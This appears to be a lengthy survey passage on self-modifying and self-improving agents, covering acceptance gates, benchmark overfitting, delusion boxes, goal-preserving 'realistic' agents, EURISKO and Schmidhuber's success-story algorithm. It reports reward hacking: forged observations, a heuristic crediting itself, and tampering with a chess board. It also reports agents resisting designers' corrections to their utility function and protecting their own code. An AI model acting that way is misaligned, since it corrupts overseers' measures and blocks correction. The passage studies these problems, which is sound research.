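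The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can edit the gates. A single edit might improve the predictor by a wide margin and also delete the capacity limit. It would pass the validation gate because of the improvement, and it would pass the capacity gate because the new predictor still lies inside the reference family. The next edit would then have no capacity limit. An agent that can change its goals could also redefine what counts as a gain. A further gate could check edits to the first two, but it would need protection as well. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates immutable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring each gate edit to include a certificate that the reachable family stays bounded, but they do not claim to have solved the regress.

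### The objection that the guarantee is for the worst case

A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every source of data, including sources designed to defeat the learner. Large neural networks often do well on real data without any useful guarantee of this kind. For a common type of network, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of weights times its logarithm, so a network with a million weights has a VC dimension of about 14 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap between measured and true error is about 17, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Networks of this size can still classify new images accurately.

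Wang and colleagues accept this. They reply that a fixed network may generalize well for reasons that worst-case theory ignores, such as regular data and a favourable training method, but that an agent that repeatedly enlarges its own model family has no general assurance that those reasons will still apply. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a statement about guarantees, but an agent can lose a guarantee without performing worse.

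The theorem's dividing line also matters less on a real computer. Suppose an agent's code and stored data must fit in a megabyte, or 8 million bits. Labelling $k$ points in every way takes $2^k$ different predictors, so the VC dimension of everything this agent could become is at most about 8 million. The reachable family is therefore bounded and learnable under the theorem, but with ε = 0.1 the formula gives a requirement of about 800 million examples, which few agents will have. The more predictors a real agent can reach, the more data it needs before a good score means much, so a capacity limit should depend on the amount of data available.

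### Choosing by the same test again and again

Experiments show how much performance agents lose when they accept changes on little evidence. The tracking agent with a code editor, described earlier, compares old and new versions over a hundred observations. Suppose its α is 0.5 and it tries 0.4. In the long run, 0.4 gives a slightly higher measured error, 2.03 instead of 2.00. But if the noise and the drift are normally distributed, 0.4 will have the lower error in more than a quarter of such trials.

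In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a benchmark can mislead an agent. If the agent tests several candidates and takes the best, it tends to pick one that scored well by chance. If it tests for many rounds, errors accumulate. A test that wrongly passes a useless change 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. And if the agent designs new candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored, it gradually fits them to the particular examples in the benchmark. Standard corrections for multiple tests address the first two problems but assume that the candidates were designed independently of the test data.

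The REUSE method shows the agent only which change, if any, was accepted, and hides the scores. Later candidates can then depend on the benchmark only through the history of decisions, and the possible histories can be counted. With eight candidates per round, there are 16 possible histories in which the agent has accepted one change before the third round. REUSE divides a fixed allowance for error among all the comparisons that could arise. If the total allowance is 5 per cent, one comparison at that point gets an allowance of about five in a million. Like the two gates, REUSE protects against overfitting by covering everything the agent might reach, but it keeps that set small by restricting feedback.

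Sun and colleagues had a language model spend 200 rounds improving a program that classifies land cover. They repeated the experiment 30 times and measured real gains on 50,000 separate examples. The table compares three acceptance rules. The first three columns of results are for a benchmark of 2,000 examples.

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes with no real gain | Final gain, in points | Final gain with 10,000 examples |
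|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured gain | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Standard correction for all tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 7.19 |

The simple rule accepted many worthless changes and still matched REUSE's final performance. In this experiment, false acceptances evidently did little lasting harm, either because each was only slightly harmful or because later changes made up for it. The standard correction avoided them but did much more harm, since on the smaller benchmark it also rejected most of the useful changes.

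Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found larger losses in agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. They ran two language models on three benchmarks of question answering and programming, for 30 rounds each, with 200 validation examples. A greedy rule accepted any change that raised the validation score. On average, 45.59 per cent of accepted changes brought no improvement on 300 test examples, although some changes must have been misclassified, because a test set of that size is also noisy. The agents' largest drop from an earlier peak averaged about 5 points, and reached 8.5 points in one setting.

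Even so, the greedy agents ended well above their starting point in every setting, with an average gain of 23.6 points. The researchers' own rule, TRUST, gained 24.8 points on average with hardly any drops, but the greedy rule finished ahead in two of the six settings. Two stricter rules, which limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, together accepted three changes across all the runs and mostly gained nothing. TRUST has a weaker guarantee. With the experiment's settings, on average no more than 30 per cent of accepted changes lose 10 points or more, so its good results owe more to how it behaved in the runs than to what Gao and colleagues proved.

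Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that the harm is often mild because successful strategies in machine learning can be described in very few words, so a search that settles on them is in effect choosing from a small family. To test this, they let one agent search for good models with repeated access to the same validation data. A fresh agent then tried to match the result using the training data and an extremely short prompt. The results support their explanation, and when they deliberately made the searching agent overfit, short prompts no longer reproduced its performance. However, their agents searched for models and did not rewrite themselves. An agent that adds to its own code in every round may accumulate details that no short prompt could convey, and it would then lose this protection against overfitting.

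## Agents that can change their own goals

The ceiling argument uses the observer's standard of performance, which the agent cannot alter by modifying itself. But an agent chooses its changes by its own evaluation criterion. If it can change that criterion too, it can improve its score either by doing the task better or by redefining what counts as a good score, and redefining is usually easier.

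### A tracking agent that sets its error to zero

Consider again the tracking agent whose editor compares an old and a new version and keeps the one with the lower error. Its step size α is 0.5, the best value, and its squared gap from the observations averages 2.00. The editor now proposes a version that differs only in its error function, which always returns zero. Whether the agent accepts it depends on which formula scores the two versions:

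| Formula used for the comparison | Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version uses its own | 2.00 | 0 | accepted |
| Both use the old one | 2.00 | 2.00 | no gain |
| Both use the new one | 0 | 0 | tie |

Suppose each version uses its own formula, so the edit passes. At first the agent tracks the number exactly as before, so the observer sees no difference. The harm comes later, because every further edit that leaves the new formula alone scores zero. If the editor accepts ties, α wanders at random, and if α reached 0, the estimate would never move again. If the editor rejects ties, the agent keeps α at 0.5 even when the drift slows down and a lower value would be better.

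The agent also can't undo the change. An edit that restored the squared gap would score about 2.00, compared with zero, so the editor would reject it. The best achievable performance hasn't changed, but the agent's score no longer gives any information about how to reach it.

### Agents that can falsify their observations

An agent with a correct error formula can still get a perfect score if it controls the readings that go into the formula. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which idealized agents would do this. These agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if it were limited only by its goal.

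Ring and Orseau give each agent a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. As part of every action, the agent writes a program for the box, and the program can replace any observation with another. They compare four agents that differ in what they value:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
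| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently, because the box tells it nothing new about the world |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if we generously assume perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

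$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, this happens at a probability of two thirds. For the goal-seeking agent, the probability can be much lower, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it can fake success in three steps and real success takes ten, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

Bill Hibbard accepts the result for reinforcement learning in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but points to examples in his earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) of agents that do not delude themselves. Such an agent computes its utility from its model of the environment instead of from raw observations. A tracking agent of this kind would score its estimate against its best guess about the true number. A reading that it had forged itself should not change that guess, so the agent would gain nothing by forging it.

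Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code into the environment, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. They consider a special case in which the code can be only the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and leaves the box returning zero. The reinforcement-learning agent always receives the maximum reward from its box while its code is intact and never receives it as the simpleton, so its utility is 1 exactly when its original code is still running. Although this agent will corrupt its inputs, its best policy is the same as that of an agent designed only to survive, which gives it a strong reason to protect its code.

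The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but it must keep finding things out as well. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

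An agent can sometimes do better by its own standards if it doesn't protect its code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent can get a larger reward than anything else could bring if it makes itself unable to act afterwards. An agent that maximizes utility accepts, which is the right choice by its own utility function if the offer is real. If the agent has misjudged the situation, it ends up with very little and can't recover.

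Falsifying one's observations is often called wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, which is entirely separate from its environment, and classifies the opportunities for wireheading that arise as parts of the agent become part of the environment. Rewriting the error formula is self-modification, but using the delusion box is not, because the box lies outside the agent and changes only its inputs.

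### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, has two models of agents that modify themselves. In the one described earlier, each action also selects the next policy. In the other, each action selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. Utility is between 0 and 1 per step, and utility $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

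(A policy in this model maps the whole history to an action, so a program that learns by a fixed procedure follows a single policy throughout, and IDBD's adjustments to α would not count as modifications here.)

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent's attitude to changing its goals depends on two details in how it values an action. One is whether it judges the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have by then. The other is whether it expects its current policy to choose its later actions, or the policy that it is about to adopt. They define three agents:

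$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right] \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

$Q$ is the value of an action, $u_t$ is the current utility function, and $u_{t+1}$ is the next one. $V^{\pi}$ is the value of the future if the agent keeps its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value under the new policy. The hedonistic agent switches to the newest utility function at every later step too, while the other two keep using $u_t$.

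Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the replacement, all moves would look equally good to the program, so it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step. The program is about to make a good move and must decide whether to attach the command that replaces its utility function.

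| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 | replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 | keeps it |

The hedonistic agent rates the future as perfect because its future self will. The ignorant agent still cares about chess, but it predicts that it will keep playing well after the change, so it is indifferent to the change and may or may not make it. The realistic agent also cares about chess, and it foresees the careless moves it would make after the change.

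Everitt and colleagues define the observer's measure as the original utility of what actually happens. By this measure, keeping the utility function is worth 6 and replacing it is worth 1.5. The realistic agent calculates exactly these values, so its good performance is, as Everitt and colleagues admit, "nearly tautological".

They prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, a policy that always installs the constant utility function is optimal. For the ignorant agent, a modification makes no difference to the value it calculates, so even an optimal policy may damage the agent at any step. For the realistic agent, if the first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

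The last proof works by induction. Suppose the policy at one step chooses optimally and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the bad case lowers the successor's expected value. Keeping the original policy would be worth strictly more, so an optimal policy would not choose the successor. The next policy therefore acts optimally too, and the same argument applies to the one after it. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's choices can lead to, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for other situations.

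*Model-based Utility Functions* had already shown that an agent would not change its utility function if it required a strict gain from every modification. Under that requirement, even the ignorant agent would be safe, because it would not modify itself when two options tie. The result for the realistic agent is stronger because that agent is safe however it breaks ties, and a designer may not know how a complicated agent breaks them.

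A realistic agent preserves its goal even if the goal is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If its designers intended the function to change as the agent learned about human values, it will prefer to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it receives a winner's reward without winning.

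### Agents that choose imperfectly

The realistic agent is safe because it always finds the best action and foresees every consequence of its changes, which no actual agent can do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers four imperfections. An agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too heavily.

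For each imperfection, they calculate the most value the agent could lose from a given step onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10 from any step onwards. The error sizes in the table are only examples and are not on a common scale.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest loss from a given step onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | 0.1 of total value, judged at the start | 0.1 at step 1, 0.8 at step 21, 6.8 at step 41, all 10 from step 45 |
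| Wrong utility function | 0.01 per step | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | 0.01 in any probability | about 1.7 at every step |
| Too much discounting | 0.9 where 0.99 is correct | about 87 out of 100 at every step |

Only the first loss grows. If ε is the shortfall that the agent tolerates at the start, the largest loss at step $t$ is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

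A loss of δ at step $t$, discounted to the first step, is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε, so δ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, capped at the maximum possible loss.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit. At each step, the agent chooses between a right action worth 1 and a wrong action worth 0, and it replaces its policy with the next in a prepared series. With the figures above, the first 44 policies choose the right action and the rest choose the wrong one. Valued from the start, the later failures lose the agent less than 0.1, so adopting the series is an acceptable choice. From step 45 on, the agent gets none of the reward still available.

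The other three imperfections cause no such decline because the agent still chooses perfectly given its errors. It never adopts a successor it judges to be worse, so by the theorem for realistic agents it keeps the same slightly wrong goal or belief indefinitely. The resulting loss is constant but can still be large. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values seven perfect steps followed by worthless ones more than seven worthless steps followed by perfect ones forever. At the correct factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

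The exponential growth depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the tolerance ε applies to the agent's first policy and is not applied again each time the agent changes. An agent that never modified itself and came within ε of the optimum in every situation would never lose more than ε. But the decline can also happen without self-modification. If the guarantee covered only the first decision, a fixed program could count its steps and start choosing wrongly at step 45.

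The growth also depends on discounting. If people cared as little about the distant future as the agent does, the loss would be only ε. Tětek and colleagues think it more likely that designers would still care about the distant future and would add discounting because planning that far ahead is too hard to compute. The lower γ is, the faster the decline can be. With γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance, the agent could lose everything only after nearly 700 steps.

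These are worst cases, and the model leaves out safeguards that could prevent them. The agent can make any change at any time, no human corrects it, and its utility function does not penalize modifications. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would show similar growth over long periods, but they leave this to later work. They also doubt that knowing about its own imperfection would make an agent safer, because its reasoning about the imperfection would be subject to the same error.

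The later paper makes one correction to the earlier theorem, which holds with probability 1 rather than in every case. Both papers assume that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so every finite sequence of observations also has a nonzero probability. The correction therefore seems to matter only if that assumption fails.

Requiring proof that each successor is safe would hold every version of the agent to a safety standard. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) builds on Orseau and Ring's model to study agents that require such proofs, and finds that their reasoning system is hard to get right. A system that is too strong may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while one that is too weak cannot approve even obviously good ones.

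### The evaluative lock

The realistic agent never gives up its original goal, because it judges every proposed goal by the original one. Koch calls the general difficulty the evaluative lock. An agent that selects a change to its criterion must use some criterion to approve the change. If it uses the old criterion, the revision still depends on the old criterion in that respect. If it uses a different one, we have to ask where that criterion came from and whether the agent can revise it too.

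Koch lists three ways in which an agent's criterion can still change. The environment can alter it without any decision by the agent. An agent can, as people sometimes do, commit itself to an experience that it expects to change its values, without knowing how they will change. An artificial agent can also test a new criterion on a copy of itself and judge the results by its existing criterion.

The tracking agent could use the third method to decide whether to replace squared error with absolute error. In a short trial, one extreme reading can affect squared error more than the choice between two step sizes does, so a copy that tunes α by absolute error may choose α more reliably. The agent could let the copy run for a long time and adopt absolute error if the copy's squared error, the old criterion, turned out lower than its own.

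The next revision would be different if the agent had deleted the squared-error formula, because the agent would then judge it only by absolute error. After many such revisions, the agent might have a criterion that it would have rejected under its first one, even though it used each criterion to approve the next. A perfectly realistic agent would foresee this and avoid any revision that led there, but an agent that looks only one revision ahead would not.

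Whether any existing system revises its own criterion depends on what counts as revision. If blind and harmful revisions count, the tracking agent that sets its error to zero would qualify, and one is easy to program. It would be much harder to find a system that represents its criterion, revises it because of that representation, and does not leave the final decision to another, fixed criterion.

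The artificial systems that Koch considers do not revise the criterion by which they judge changes to themselves. When developers train a language model on human ratings and then adjust the reward, either the developers make the change or a fixed higher-level criterion governs it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection criteria also come from outside. Some language-model systems change their evaluators alongside their agents, but if a fixed benchmark decides whether a new evaluator is better, the system has revised only a tool for meeting its criterion. Koch does not regard revision of the criterion itself as established in humans either. A person who changes a belief about how to think may only be changing a strategy, unless that belief was also the standard by which they judged other changes.

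## Early self-modifying programs and the success-story algorithm

An agent that edits itself needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones, and the early designs differ most in how they do this. In a 1965 essay, I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines surpass people at designing machines, but he described no program that could start it and no method for judging edits.

### EURISKO

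In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Douglas Lenat built one of the first programs that could change its own methods. His earlier program, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as looking at extreme cases. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and it made fewer and fewer discoveries as it moved away from the concepts Lenat had in mind when he wrote its rules. His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same format as concepts, so a heuristic could inspect and rewrite other heuristics, or itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

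EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. In 1981, Lenat won a national tournament with a fleet he had developed with the program. He won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. But Lenat had weeded out the program's poor results himself, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win.

Lenat also reported that one new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth, the number EURISKO used as its evaluation criterion. The heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable, so it could raise its worth without finding anything itself.

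Other doubts concern how much the program did by itself. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM had worked largely because small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics, which is not true of most subjects. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997), Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering added that Lenat's approach sometimes needed a person to define which concepts were interesting. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), Schmidhuber judged that EURISKO and other earlier systems could modify too little of themselves, lacked a convincing way to credit changes for later results, or both. He was promoting a rival design, but EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic supports his complaint about credit.

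### Evolution applied to its own operators

Schmidhuber's interest in the problem began in 1986, when he and two fellow students evolved programs in Prolog. Their algorithm made new programs by mutating existing ones and by crossover, which combines parts of two programs. The programs improved, but the mutation and crossover operators stayed the same.

In his diploma thesis of 1987, Schmidhuber proposed to evolve the operators too, which he called meta-evolution:

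1. The lowest pool contains programs that attempt the task, and their rewards depend on their results.
2. A second pool contains programs that modify programs in the lowest pool. Their rewards depend on how well the modified programs perform.
3. A third pool contains programs that modify those in the second pool, and further pools can follow without limit.

For the tracking agent, the lowest pool might contain formulas for updating the estimate. A program in the second pool might change one constant in a formula, and a program in the third might modify that program so that it changes two constants at once.

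Programs at higher levels take more runs of the task to evaluate. If judging a modifying program requires testing ten of the programs it produces, a program in the second pool needs ten runs, one in the third needs 100, and one in the fourth needs 1,000. Something outside the pools also has to produce the programs in the highest one, however many pools exist at the time.

Schmidhuber came to find the separate levels unnatural. A later part of the thesis explored languages in which a program could modify itself, so that one program could do the work of every level. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, counts these designs as an early form of reinforcement learning in which the agent also learns how to learn. In 1994, however, he wrote that the designs had no convincing way to decide which changes deserved credit. He next tried neural networks that change their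 own weights, then returned to self-modifying programs, this time with a new rule for accepting changes.

### A policy that changes its own probabilities

The agents of 1994 to 1997 follow what Schmidhuber calls a self-modifying policy. The policy is a row of program cells, each holding a probability for every possible instruction, and the agent learns by changing these probabilities. To act, the agent draws an instruction at random from the current cell's probabilities, draws the instruction's arguments from the cells that follow, executes the instruction and moves on.

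One version from 1997 has 50 cells and seven instructions. Three do arithmetic, one copies a number and one jumps back to the first cell. The other two are for self-modification:

- **IncProb** raises one probability in one cell by 15 per cent and then rescales all the probabilities in that cell, including the raised one, so that they sum to 1 again. Its arguments determine which cell and which probability.
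- **EndSelfMod** ends a series of changes, blocks further ones for a while, and determines how many rewards must arrive before the agent evaluates the series.

Each instruction starts with a probability of 1/7, or 14.3 per cent, in every cell. One use of IncProb raises this to about 16.1 per cent. Since IncProb is one of the seven instructions, it can also raise or lower its own probability, which changes how often the agent modifies itself. Changes to the cells that supply IncProb's arguments affect what the agent modifies. The agent can therefore change its modification mechanism without a separate program for each level of modification.

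No probability can fall below 0.001, so the agent will eventually execute IncProb, however rare it becomes. The agent therefore cannot permanently set its own rate of change to zero.

At first these changes are blind, because the agent draws them at random. The 1994 version also has an instruction that copies one of the policy's probabilities into working memory, where other instructions can use it. If the copied probability influences a later change, that change is reflexive in Koch's sense.

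### Checkpoints and the success-story rule

Most random changes to a program are useless or harmful, so the agent needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Schmidhuber's rule, later called the success-story algorithm, compares the reward per unit of time that followed each change. The agent never restarts, so it can't try the same situation with and without a change, and has to judge each change by everything that has happened since.

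Before a change, the agent saves the old probabilities on a stack, a list in which it adds and removes entries only at the top. The stack also holds checkpoints, each of which records a time and the total reward up to that time. Write $R(t)$ for the total reward by time $t$. When a check is due, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. If there are no checkpoints on the stack, it adds one for the current time and stops.
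2. Otherwise it calculates the reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint and since the one before. If there is only one checkpoint, it uses the start of its life for the comparison.
3. If the rate since the latest checkpoint is higher, all remaining changes stay. The agent adds a checkpoint for the current time and stops.
4. If not, it restores the probabilities that it saved after the latest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint, and returns to step 1.

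Let $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_V$ be the checkpoints that survive a check at time $t$, from oldest to newest. They satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

Suppose an agent has checkpoints at time 400, when its total reward was 80, and at time 800, when its total reward was 220. It runs a check at time 1000, when the total is 300, and another at time 1200, when the total is 330.

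| Rate measured since | Check at time 1000 | Check at time 1200 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 300/1000 = 0.30 | 330/1200 = 0.275 |
| Checkpoint at 400 | 220/600 = 0.37 | 250/800 = 0.3125 |
| Checkpoint at 800 | 80/200 = 0.40 | 110/400 = 0.275 |
| Checkpoint at 1000 | – | 30/200 = 0.15 |

At time 1000, the rates rise from each row to the next, so every change stays, and the agent adds a checkpoint for time 1000. By time 1200, reward has slowed down. The rate since 1000 is 0.15, below the 0.275 since 800, so the agent undoes any changes it made after time 1000 and removes that checkpoint. The latest checkpoint is now 800, and its rate of 0.275 is below the 0.3125 since 400, so the agent also undoes the changes it made between 800 and 1000. The rate since 400 is still above the rate over the agent's whole life, so the changes made between 400 and 800 stay. The agent then adds a checkpoint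 for time 1200.

The agent compares only two rates at a time, although the formula is a whole chain. Between checkpoints, the agent earned 0.20 per step up to time 400, 0.35 from 400 to 800, and 0.40 from 800 to 1000. The rate since 400 is an average of the last two stretches, so the rate since 800 exceeds it exactly when the newest stretch has a higher rate than the one before. The older comparison, 0.35 against 0.20, can't change because both stretches are over. The agent therefore has to check only the newest stretch, unless that stretch fails the check and merges with the one before it.

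Undoing a change restores the earlier probabilities, but the low reward after time 1000 still counts against the changes made before 800, so a late check can remove good changes along with bad ones. If reward had continued at 0.15 per step with no check until time 3000, the total would have been 600. The rate since 400 would then have been 0.20, no better than the rate for the whole life, and the agent would have undone everything after time 400.

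A check can also come too early, because a change may take time to bring any reward, and two changes may be useful only together. In the 1994 version, the agent checks after every instruction except while a series of changes is in progress. The 1997 versions let the policy influence the waiting time through the EndSelfMod instruction. An agent could try to protect its changes by postponing the check, but any time that passes without reward lowers its reward rate.

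The clock also counts the time the agent spends learning. If the agent spent half its time adjusting probabilities without earning more reward as a result, its reward per unit of time would fall and it would undo the changes responsible. The rule therefore takes into account the overhead of being modifiable, the same overhead that can invalidate the argument about performance ceilings.

### The first experiments, with self-modification on and off

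Schmidhuber tested the 1994 version on two small tasks, each lasting a billion time steps. In one, the agent had to write the correct number into each of 30 variables, and every 1,000 steps it received a reward equal to how many variables were correct. In the other, it had to find its way through a 9-by-6 maze to a goal with a fixed reward. He ran each task once with the self-modifying instructions enabled and once with them disabled.

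| Task | Instructions disabled | Instructions working |
|---|---|---|
| Correct variables out of 30 | 1.4 on average | 23.7 at the end |
| Steps from start to goal in the maze | 12,637 on average | 79.7 at the end |

The agent improved in bursts. Its shortest path through the maze stayed at 83 steps for more than five million time steps, then fell to 32 within another two and a half million. At the end of the run, self-modifications from 104 series remained in place.

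These results show that the agent can learn from very little built-in knowledge. They are weaker evidence that it learned *how to learn*, because it could not learn at all with the instructions disabled. The stack provides some more direct evidence. At one point in the first task, five of 167 saved changes had altered the probability of a self-modifying instruction in a single cell, and eight had altered the probability of ending a series of changes. Schmidhuber describes the experiments as illustrations rather than a statistical evaluation.

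### Testing the rule with a fixed learning method

Schmidhuber and colleagues also tested the success-story rule separately from self-modifying policies. Their learner used Levin search, which runs in phases. In each phase, every sufficiently probable program gets a time limit proportional to its probability, and the limits double from one phase to the next. An adaptive version raises the probabilities of the instructions in any successful program, which makes similar programs easier to find later. The method for adjusting the probabilities is fixed, so the experiment tests only whether it helps to undo some of the adjustments.

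The learner had to find programs that led from a starting point to several goals in a maze of 23 by 23 fields. It began with four goals, and after every ten rounds the researchers added a more distant one, up to seven. In one condition they reset the probabilities whenever they added a goal, and in the other the learner kept them. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and condition. The table gives the total number of steps, in thousands.

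| Method | Probabilities reset | Probabilities carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search alone | 1,670 | 1,820 |
| Adaptive search with the success-story rule | 1,050 | 873 |

The rule made carrying experience over to the next set of goals better than starting again, when without it doing so had been worse. The sixth goal shows why. After finding the fifth goal, the search strongly favoured the simplest program that reached it, which ended with an instruction to walk forward and turn right. A program for the sixth goal needed a jump there instead. As the search went on without reward, the learner undid its latest adjustments, and jumps became likely again. By the end of the run it had kept 63 adjustments, compared with 996 in the search without the rule.

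The rule also made the learner less sensitive to its learning rate. With the rule, the learner solved every task at all 95 rates that the researchers tried, while the search without the rule often failed when the learning rate was high and it carried its probabilities over. But even with the rule, a learner that had carried its probabilities over needed more steps in the last round for each set of goals (9,920 in total) than one that had reset them (6,230). Old experience helped the learner solve new problems but could make the best solution harder to find.

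### Learning a sequence of functions

The next experiment used the self-modifying policy with seven instructions. The agent received random numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ and had to store the value of a function of them in a certain memory cell. The first function was $x + y$, followed by $x + y - z$ and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of $x + y - z$. The researchers moved gradually from each function to the next as the agent earned rewards faster. They set the wait before each check to five rewards.

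After about 100 million trials the agent could compute the last function almost perfectly. Its most probable program was short:

1. Subtract $y$ from $z$.
2. Subtract the result from $x$, which gives $x + y - z$.
3. Square the result three times, which gives the eighth power.
4. Jump back to the first cell.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that a random search for the last function would have taken about $10^{17}$ trials, a billion times as many as the agent needed. The agent had already practised on the easier functions, so this figure reflects the benefit of the whole setup, including the order of the tasks, and not just self-modification.

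The agent made about 500,000 changes to its probabilities during its life, of which about 200 survived. It used IncProb much more often soon after the start, and much less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. This fits the idea that it had learned when to modify itself. A better test would have included an agent with fixed probabilities for IncProb, to see whether being able to change them made learning faster. The researchers say their plot gives only a "vague idea" of what was going on.

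### Two agents, two keys and two doors

The most complicated experiment had two agents in an area of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. To reach the goal, they had to complete a series of steps:

1. Agent A finds a key and opens the first door for agent B.
2. Agent B goes through the door and finds a second key.
3. Agent B opens the second door, which clears the way to the goal.
4. Either agent reaches the goal.

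The agents could see at most 50 pixels ahead and received no reward for the intermediate steps. The agent that touched the goal received a reward of 5 and the other received 3, so they had reason both to cooperate and to compete.

At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles, where a cycle is one pass through the basic loop of acting and checking. Within 130,000 trials, or a billion cycles, the average trial length over four runs fell by a factor of 60. This brought it to about 5,000 cycles, the figure given on a slide in Schmidhuber's *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*. Several variants of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, could not solve the task.

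Each agent's partner was part of its changing environment. The success-story rule can be applied here because it doesn't require the environment to stay the same. But it can't separate the effects of an agent's own changes from those of its partner's. If agent B learns to find its key faster, agent A's rewards also come faster, and A may keep a useless change it made just before.

### Later tests in mazes

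These policies did less well in a much later experiment. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) compared a self-modifying policy with a deep recurrent Q-network, a neural network with a memory and a fixed learning procedure. Neither agent knew where an episode began or ended. In ten easy mazes, the self-modifying policy ended at about 30 per cent of the best possible reward rate, against 70 per cent for the Q-network. In ten difficult mazes, it ended at 2 to 2.5 per cent, against about 40 per cent for the Q-network. The self-modifying policy had mostly learned to prefer one direction.

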